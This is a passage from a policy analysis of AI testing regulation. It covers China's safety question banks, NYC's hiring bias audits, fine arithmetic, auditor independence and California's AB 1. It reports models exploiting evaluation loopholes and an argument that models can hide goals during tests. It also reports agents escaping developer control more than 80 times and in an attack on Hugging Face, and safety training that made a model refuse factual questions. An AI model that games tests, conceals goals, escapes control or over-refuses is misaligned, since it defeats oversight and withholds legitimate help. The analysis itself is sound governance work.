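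Developers therefore have to pay for question banks, data checks and training that teaches a model when to refuse. This training can also make a model answer fewer factual questions. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that its R1 model scored about 64% on a test of factual questions in Chinese because safety training had made it refuse some of them. DeepSeek said the model would have scored above 70% without that training. Such training helps a model meet the standard, though DeepSeek did not say that the standard was the reason for it.

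The tests require little work. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each answer, the 1,600 answers in the last three rows take 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person. The standard does not require anything comparable to the long laboratory trial with beginners described at the start. The 2024 document warned developers about deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but set no sample size or pass rate for any of them. When DeepSeek released R1, it published no tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

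A single pass rate can also conceal a serious weakness. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them on one particular risk. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those. A model that fails all of them can still score 97.5%, and one that fails completely on four such risks can still reach 90%. An average pass rate suits frequent, fairly mild failures, such as rude or biased remarks, but it is a poor test for dangers where a single accurate answer to a dangerous question could do enormous harm.

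### Open standards and fixed lists

An open standard, such as "state of the art" testing, keeps up with changes in models more easily than a fixed list does. When researchers find a better way to draw out a model's hacking ability, the open standard covers it without any change in the law. China's standard partly addresses this by requiring developers to update their question banks at least monthly, but new questions about the same 31 risks will not reveal a danger that isn't on the list.

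Under the open standard, a developer that invents a better test and publishes it may raise the requirements for every company. The developer might welcome this if rivals would find the test harder to run, because it would increase their costs. But if the test is also expensive for the developer, or likely to delay its next release, it might prefer to keep the test private or never develop it. The EU's rule could therefore spread good existing tests while giving developers less reason to devise demanding new ones.

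Enforcement is the larger problem. An official can show that a developer broke China's standard by counting questions and unacceptable answers, although people may disagree about which answers are acceptable. To show that a developer's tests fell short of the state of the art, the AI Office would have to establish that a better method existed, that the developer should have used it and that the difference mattered. The developer will usually know more than the AI Office about all three. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

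In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups also warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Until it can, a developer that does less than the Code requires runs a fairly small risk of being caught, and the Code's high standard may raise investment less than a lower standard that officials could check.

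Fixed tests are easier to enforce but also easier to game. Under China's standard, the developer assembles its own question bank, so it can train its model on the test questions. For example, a model that gave acceptable answers to 98% of the questions it had practised but only 80% of new ones would pass the developer's assessment, but would fail if officials used 1,000 questions of their own. Models may also find shortcuts without the developer's help, since Bengio and colleagues report that they increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations.

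Both approaches may be unable to test for some properties. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour cannot show that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that conceals its goal during a test produces the same results as a model without one. They want regulators to give such tests less weight and also collect evidence from inside the model. They consider behavioural tests good enough to measure bias or to show that a model has a dangerous ability. Of the seven policies they examine most closely, they rate Singapore's AI Verify, which breaks broad principles into specific tests and questions, as having the best match between claims and evidence.

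These ratings are the authors' judgements. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce risks, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. Still, the argument helps show where each approach would be useful. A fixed test suits bias in hiring software because the measure is simple and a regulator can repeat the calculation. For loss of control, a fixed behavioural test would mostly reward developers for passing it, and researchers still disagree about what a good test would be.

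A law could require developers to run a short list of common tests and also to look for any other dangers. The common tests would let officials compare developers and would stop the least careful developers from doing almost no testing. The regulator would have to write new test questions regularly and keep them secret until the test, so that developers couldn't train their models on them. Writing the questions and judging the work that developers do beyond the list would both take public money and skilled staff.

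## Mandatory bias audits in hiring and other decisions

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its test for bias in hiring software is simple enough that any official could repeat it with a calculator. Researchers have studied the law's effects more closely than those of any other AI testing law, and most of their findings are discouraging. Few employers have published an audit, and for two years the city did little to find out why.

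### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers programs that use machine learning or statistics to score, rank or select candidates for a job or a promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, employers and employment agencies may not use such a tool unless they ensure that it has had a bias audit, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The vendor that develops and sells the tool has no duty under the law. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's powers, since most vendors are based elsewhere.

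The employer must have the tool tested every year by an independent auditor with no financial stake in the result. The employer must also post a summary on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool to assess them.

The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool passes 80 of 200 men and 56 of 200 women to the interview stage. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a hiring method needs a closer look, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Passing eight more women would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

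Under Local Law 144, the employer has to publish the 0.70 result but can keep using the tool unchanged, and the vendor doesn't have to fix anything. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the figure could help a rejected candidate who sues.

The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for each combination of race and sex, which can produce 23 ratios for one tool. The audit may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. It doesn't cover age or disability.

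Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss bias in who gets selected. If 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, the ratio between the groups is 1.00. But the employer may interview only the top 40 candidates, and if those are 30 men and 10 women, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

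Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calculates that one violation lasting all year could cost up to $547,500. It adds that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so the true maximum is unclear.

### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues also made the best early attempt to count audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers such as shops and warehouses.

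These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some use no such software. Others use it but consider themselves exempt, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

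Two employers could buy the same tool and only one of them need an audit. The law applies to an employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a work sample 30% each, but not to one that weights all three equally, even though the software treats candidates the same way in both cases. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and candidates have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

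Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A researcher can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 and found that lobbying by employers and vendors had helped to narrow the definition. One interviewee said the definition "creates huge loopholes".

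Several auditors said in the interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups and took it down before the students began their search, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

An employer can save money by keeping a bad audit result private. If it has a 1% chance of having to pay the $547,500 penalty, the expected cost of withholding the result is $5,475. If publishing a ratio of 0.70 raises its chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case by one percentage point, publication costs it $10,000 on average.

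The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones. In the reports the students found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.80. Auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fall below that level.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit they could find.

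In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is compatible with the small number of low ratios in the earlier study, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be included in the 53%. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

Even a good ratio can be unreliable, because many candidates decline to state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some candidates. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much that could matter. If *n* candidates are known to belong to a group, *k* of them passed, and *x* candidates are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate must lie between

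*k* / (*n* + *x*) and (*k* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose 80 of 200 men and 72 of 200 women pass, and another 50 candidates do not state their sex. Leaving out those 50, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.90. If all 50 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.72 if none of them passed, because the women's rate would be 72 / 250, or 28.8%, and would rise to 1.22 if they all passed.

On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.80. The researchers recognise that the missing candidates are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed instead that these candidates had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

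The law also lets an auditor pool data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer can post a reassuring audit that contains little or none of its own data, even if that employer sets a much higher passing score than the others. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use artificial data, as happened in 16% of the reports. One audit used candidate scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. These audits may have satisfied the law, but they could not have shown how the tool treats real candidates.

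An auditor can also influence the result by choosing which data to use. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the city's guidance barely covers sampling. Other auditors described clients that guessed missing information about candidates, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its candidates were women.

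### How the city enforced the law

DCWP lacked the staff to enforce the law. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency relied mostly on complaints, but rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved, let alone whether the law required an audit.

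A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that DCWP had received only two complaints in the law's first two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). That may partly be because some complaints never reached DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls did not get through to the agency (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)).

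The Comptroller's staff then rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. The 17 were potential, unproven violations, and one company could account for several. Because all 32 companies had published something, the comparison misses any employer that should have published an audit and didn't.

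DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, though their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

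The agency has since gained more money and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took over in January 2026. In May he told the Council that DCWP could now employ 561 people, the most in its history, but had filled only 409 of the posts (Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). None of the more than a dozen enforcement actions he listed was under Local Law 144.

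By the autumn the agency was paying more attention to AI. Levine set out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November the law firm WilmerHale sent clients a warning, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Such advice may lead some employers to commission audits before DCWP fines anyone.

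New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an AI office inside DCWP to receive complaints and recommend enforcement, but the office could not impose fines itself.

### Whether vendors began testing

Vendors may be testing their tools more than the small number of published audits suggests. An employer can't carry out an audit without data from the vendor, so the law could push vendors to test more even though it places a duty only on the tools' users.

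There is some evidence that New York City's audit requirement led vendors to invest in bias testing. Of the 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found before their interviews, five came from vendors that had no obligation to publish anything. A vendor with an audit ready can offer it to every customer in the city, which helps sell the product. Clients also paid for audits that weren't published, so counts of published reports miss some of the spending.

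Auditors also described helping some clients to organise their data, train staff and reduce the bias they had found, and two said this work paid better than the audits. One said the audits had led clients to discuss the responsible use of AI for the first time. Clients did pay for these services, although auditors have an interest in describing them as worthwhile.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors often resisted handing over data, and that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers hindered audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in New York City, which is legitimate but leads to no testing.

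The number of reports also overstates the number of tests, because several employers can report the same analysis. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools made by HireVue, a large vendor of interview software, and Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that these contained results from the same analyses. Sharing an audit saves money and may be the only way a small employer can afford one.

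Some of the testing might have happened without Local Law 144, which New York City passed in late 2021. One vendor, pymetrics, had researchers at Northeastern University audit its software in 2020, and another, HireVue, published the results of an outside audit in January 2021. But a council member had proposed the law in early 2020, so the vendors may have been preparing for it.

It is also unclear whether the testing lasted. The law requires a new audit every year, but of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. The employers that had no new report may have stopped using their tools, or may have skipped the audit because they thought nobody was checking.

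The law probably caused some additional testing, mostly by vendors with large customers in New York City. Much of it was the minimum calculation the law required, which shows whether outcomes differ between groups but not why. There is no sign that the law affected the developers of general-purpose models. If a vendor builds its hiring tool on such a model, the audit covers the finished tool, and the model's developer doesn't have to do anything.

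### Laws that forbid unequal outcomes

Other American rules differ from Local Law 144 mainly in what happens after a bad result. The table shows their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Who has to test | Are results public? | Can a biased outcome break the rule? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer, through an independent auditor | Yes | No | In force |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 version | Companies using the system; developers document their own evaluations | No | Yes, if the company failed to take reasonable care | Replaced before it took effect |
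| Colorado AI Act, 2026 version | Nobody | No | No, but other laws apply | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado insurance rules | Insurer | No | Yes, unless insurance costs justify it | In force for life, car and health insurers |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Nobody | No | Yes | In force since January 2026 |

Colorado's original act would have done the most to increase bias testing by developers. It covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and education, and required both developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers would have had to tell their customers how they had evaluated a system for bias and what they had done about any problems. Courts would have presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the act's specific duties, which would have given it a reason to test even if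 it thought an investigation unlikely.

Businesses objected to the cost and to the vagueness of "reasonable care". The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new version drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. It relies on telling people when an automated system affects an important decision, explaining unfavourable decisions and offering human review. Developers must still tell customers about a system's intended uses and known limits, but they can do that without running a new bias test.

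Companies preparing for the original act may still have done some extra testing. As with the EU's postponed rules, a drop in testing after the act was changed would suggest that they did.

Colorado's rules for insurers have proved more durable. They began with life insurers in November 2023 and now also cover car and health insurers. An insurer that uses outside data or algorithms must have a system for detecting unfair discrimination, document its testing and report to the state's insurance regulator. Groves and colleagues note that the rules do not require an independent audit. But the regulator already supervises these companies, so an insurer cannot avoid attention by privately deciding that it is exempt.

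The insurance regulator also drafted a rule in 2023 that would have dealt with missing data by requiring life insurers to estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then compare approval rates and prices. New York City forbids auditors to use such estimates. They are often wrong about individuals but can be accurate enough to reveal a large gap between groups. The alternative, leaving out everyone who declines to answer, may distort the result more.

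Illinois does not require employers to test AI for bias. Amendments to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to tell people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The prohibition covers discrimination whether or not it is intended, and it includes age and disability, which New York City's audits leave out. The National Law Review reported that a hearing on the draft rules for implementing the amendments was still on hold in June 2026.

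A ban on discriminatory effects gives employers a better reason to fix a biased tool than a requirement to publish a ratio does. The ban's effect on testing is less certain, because employers, like developers, may avoid tests whose results could be used against them in court.

California has tried to give employers more reason to test for bias. Its employment rules, in force since October 2025, let courts and officials consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers can therefore use careful testing in their defence, and have less evidence to offer if they never tested. By summer 2026, state regulators were looking more closely at hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

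Job applicants can also sue vendors, which Local Law 144 does not regulate directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker blamed a vendor's screening software for more than 100 rejections. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 allowed a nationwide claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over to proceed. A vendor facing such a claim has reason to test for age bias regardless of New York City's requirements.

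Federal enforcement against workplace discrimination has weakened. American employment law has long recognised "disparate impact", under which a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages one group without good business reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law at work, then moved to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. The president cannot repeal the underlying law by order, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

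This matters for New York City because the designers of Local Law 144 left others to act on the audit results. Wright and colleagues describe the risk of action by the federal commission as one of the pressures meant to make employers choose fairer tools. That risk also gave employers a reason to hide bad audits. Without it, an employer with a ratio of 0.70 has less to fear from publishing the figure, but also less reason to pay for a better tool.

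## Inspection, independent evaluators and penalties

New York City could fine an employer more than half a million dollars a year for a missing bias audit, but it hardly looked for missing audits, so the fine frightened few employers. The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. A fine on its own gives a profit-seeking company a reason to obey a rule only if

*q* × *F* > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the regulator catches the company and makes it pay, *F* is the fine, and *c* is the money the company saves by not complying.

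### How large a fine has to be

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a developer could save $5 million by skipping a required test and had a 20% chance of being caught, the maximum fine would cost it $0.2 million on average, leaving it $4.8 million ahead. Hiring more inspectors would not deter it, because even a certain $1 million fine is less than the $5 million saved. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $25 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average.

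The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. At the same 20% chance of paying that maximum, the expected cost is $120 million. Even at a 1% chance, it is $6 million, more than the test costs.

If the test also delayed a release and cost the developer $150 million in sales, skipping it would save $155 million, and the European fine would no longer be enough to deter this. The 3% is also a maximum, and the Commission may stay well below it in a first case. California's limit applies to each violation, so the maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated each of 30 days of use without the test as a separate violation, the maximum would be $30 million and the expected fine $6 million.

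A developer that gets caught usually loses more than the fine. Customers and recruits may go elsewhere, and a judge may order it to stop training or withdraw a model. The test is also worth something to the developer, because it may prevent an accident that the developer would have to pay for. With *L* for the other losses and *b* for the test's own value to the developer, the condition becomes

*b* + *q* × (*F* + *L*) > *c*

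If exposure would cost the developer $40 million in lost business, California's $1 million fine becomes a $41 million loss. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $8.2 million, which exceeds the $5 million cost of the test, so the developer runs the test even if it has no other value to the developer. A court order that halted sales for 30 days would cost $300 million if the product earned $10 million a day.

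### The enforcement record

The chance that a developer pays a penalty for a breach, *q*, depends on whether outsiders notice the breach, whether the state pursues it, and whether the state wins. If outsiders notice 80% of breaches, and the state pursues half of those and wins half of its cases, *q* is only 20%. In an early dispute over SB 53, outsiders noticed the possible breach at once, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether the law had been broken.

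In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own Preparedness Framework. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment once a model reached that rating. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

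OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI's reading also gives developers less reason to invent tests, because a developer can postpone a safeguard that depends on a test result for as long as it has no such test.

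The same month, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. Anyone could see from the scores that the promise might apply, but it was much harder for outsiders to check whether Google had kept it.

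California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The cover page of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices, and a statute on public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger or obstruct the community at large. It does not cite SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), a summary of a bill that would widen the duty to report, states that it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for reporting, which may explain the omission.

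Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment with their usual safeguards removed, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. He says it admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but provided little in response to his subpoenas beyond public information and redacted messages.

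Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. The case had barely begun by early December, since a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

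Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can ask for up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The orders Bonta wants may matter more than the money. An abatement order requires a defendant to remove a hazard, which here could mean paying for stronger containment and closer monitoring. OpenAI had already tightened both after July, so the amount of additional investment would depend on what remained to be done.

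The suit could also discourage monitoring, because one of its most damaging figures, the 80 losses of control, came from OpenAI itself. A duty to publish results can discourage testing in the same way. To avoid discouraging monitoring, a law would have to punish developers more severely for failing to monitor or report than for an incident they report promptly.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

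Developers currently judge most of their own compliance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding one would have forced a costly slowdown. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. An outside auditor has less at stake in the result, but a developer that hires the auditor can pass on some of the pressure.

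The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required them to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial of an alternative with 473 factories. They picked about half at random for a new system, which differed in four ways:

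- The factory no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back to some factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

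The factories responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. More honest reports evidently changed what the factories did, and presumably what they spent. But the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, so an honest report could lead to serious penalties. The trial also cannot show how much each change contributed, because most of them began at the same time.

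More inspection alone achieved much less. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists describe a second trial in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled the inspection rate at randomly selected factories. Compliance rose only slightly. The additional inspections had to be random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of factories that officials had chosen themselves. For AI, this suggests that an evaluator who can follow up suspicions is more useful than one who makes a fixed number of routine checks.

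AI evaluation is harder than these audits. A second technician can return to the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A test of hacking ability has no legal limit to compare against, and its result depends on how much effort the testers put into getting the model to show that ability, so two honest teams can disagree. Repeat measurements would work best for automated tests, which a second team can rerun, and worst for open-ended judgements about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

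Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers is also difficult, because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and only a few companies build one. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job. AI evaluators also need more cooperation than those auditors, who needed little beyond a visit to a factory's chimneys and drains. Evaluators need unreleased models, internal records and answers from staff, which a developer that resents their findings can be slow to provide. They are therefore more likely to inflate results by asking narrow questions and drawing mild conclusions than by inventing numbers.

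### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have started to let outsiders work inside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this access. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

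OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could reveal far more than testing the public version of a model. Someone inside the company can compare a safety report with what the company did and ask why a planned test never took place. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, they could have asked before release whether OpenAI had a way to measure long-term autonomy.

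The agreed scopes are a weakness because an evaluator admitted to study a company's finished model might never see the agents the company uses for research, where the 2026 escapes happened. Banking had a similar problem in 2012, when traders at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion even though dozens of federal examiners worked inside the bank. A United States Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had left data on the traders' unit out of some of its regular reports to its regulator.

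The companies also chose their evaluators. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which frees it from one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. But a developer that dislikes a report can still decline to renew the arrangement. Redactions create a similar but smaller problem, because the company has a say in what counts as confidential. Marking every redaction and sending the full text to a regulator would limit abuse.

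Neither company had a legal duty to do this, though both may have been thinking about one. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that in September 2026 Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to consider whether California should require embedded evaluators. Both announcements came after his request, but also after the summer's break-ins.

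### What California's AB 1 would require

Newsom's group, which advised the state's Government Operations Agency, reported in November. Its members were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Its recommendations depart from SB 53, which relies on rules that developers write for themselves. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

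On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would turn many of these recommendations into law. A companion bill, SB 27, concerns how developers divide their compute. The table compares AB 1 as introduced with the law it would amend.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the law | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
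| Who has the strictest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | As the developer's own framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside evaluators | Not required | Assigned by the state and embedded in large developers |
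| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Emergency orders | None | The state can suspend a model's training, use or release |

The new spending test would cover start-ups whose revenue is too low for SB 53's main duties to apply. Mowshowitz explains that AB 1 would also count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. The bill would cover incidents like those of the summer as well. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, much of what the public knows about those incidents came from the companies' voluntary reports.

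The duty to assess models before internal use would probably add the most testing. Developers already test models before release, for commercial reasons and because of European law, but a model used only inside the company has no customers who might complain. The incidents of 2026 have already led developers to do more of this work, so the law might mainly keep them from cutting back later.

State assignment of evaluators would adopt one of the four reforms in the Gujarat trial. California has begun to prepare for some of the others. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Rechecking a sample of the evaluators' work would bring the arrangement closer to the one that succeeded in Gujarat.

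Embedded evaluators would raise the chance of detection, but this would achieve little if the penalty stayed small. In the example of the $5 million test and a $1 million fine, raising the chance of detection from 20% to 80% would increase the expected fine from $0.2 million to only $0.8 million. The emergency orders could be a much stronger deterrent. If skipping the test carried an 80% chance of a suspension that cost the developer $50 million, the expected loss would be $40 million.

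However, developers have to believe that the state would use the power. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend training, use or release. Officials might hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and millions of customers rely on. Suspending a training run or a planned release would disrupt far fewer outsiders, so that threat is more credible. Emergency orders are also meant for serious danger and would be ill-suited to punishing late paperwork, so larger ordinary fines still have a role.

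Bonta's office is sponsoring the bill, and Mowshowitz lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcomed it, speaking for themselves. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation after the report, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators may still change the bill considerably.

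### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

Ten evaluators at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million per developer. That would be negligible for a company the size of Anthropic, but almost 5% of the research budget of a developer just above AB 1's $100 million threshold. The state could reduce the burden by sending smaller teams to smaller developers.

The largest developers would lose more from delay than from salaries. If researchers had to wait two weeks for a risk assessment before using each new model, a developer that released four models a year would lose eight weeks of use. Preventing accidents would also avoid delays, but OpenAI's pause after the September escape lasted only 11 days, so the comparison favours AB 1 only if assessments are quick or prevent something much worse. Evaluators who already work inside the company could start before a model is finished, which should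 save some of that time.

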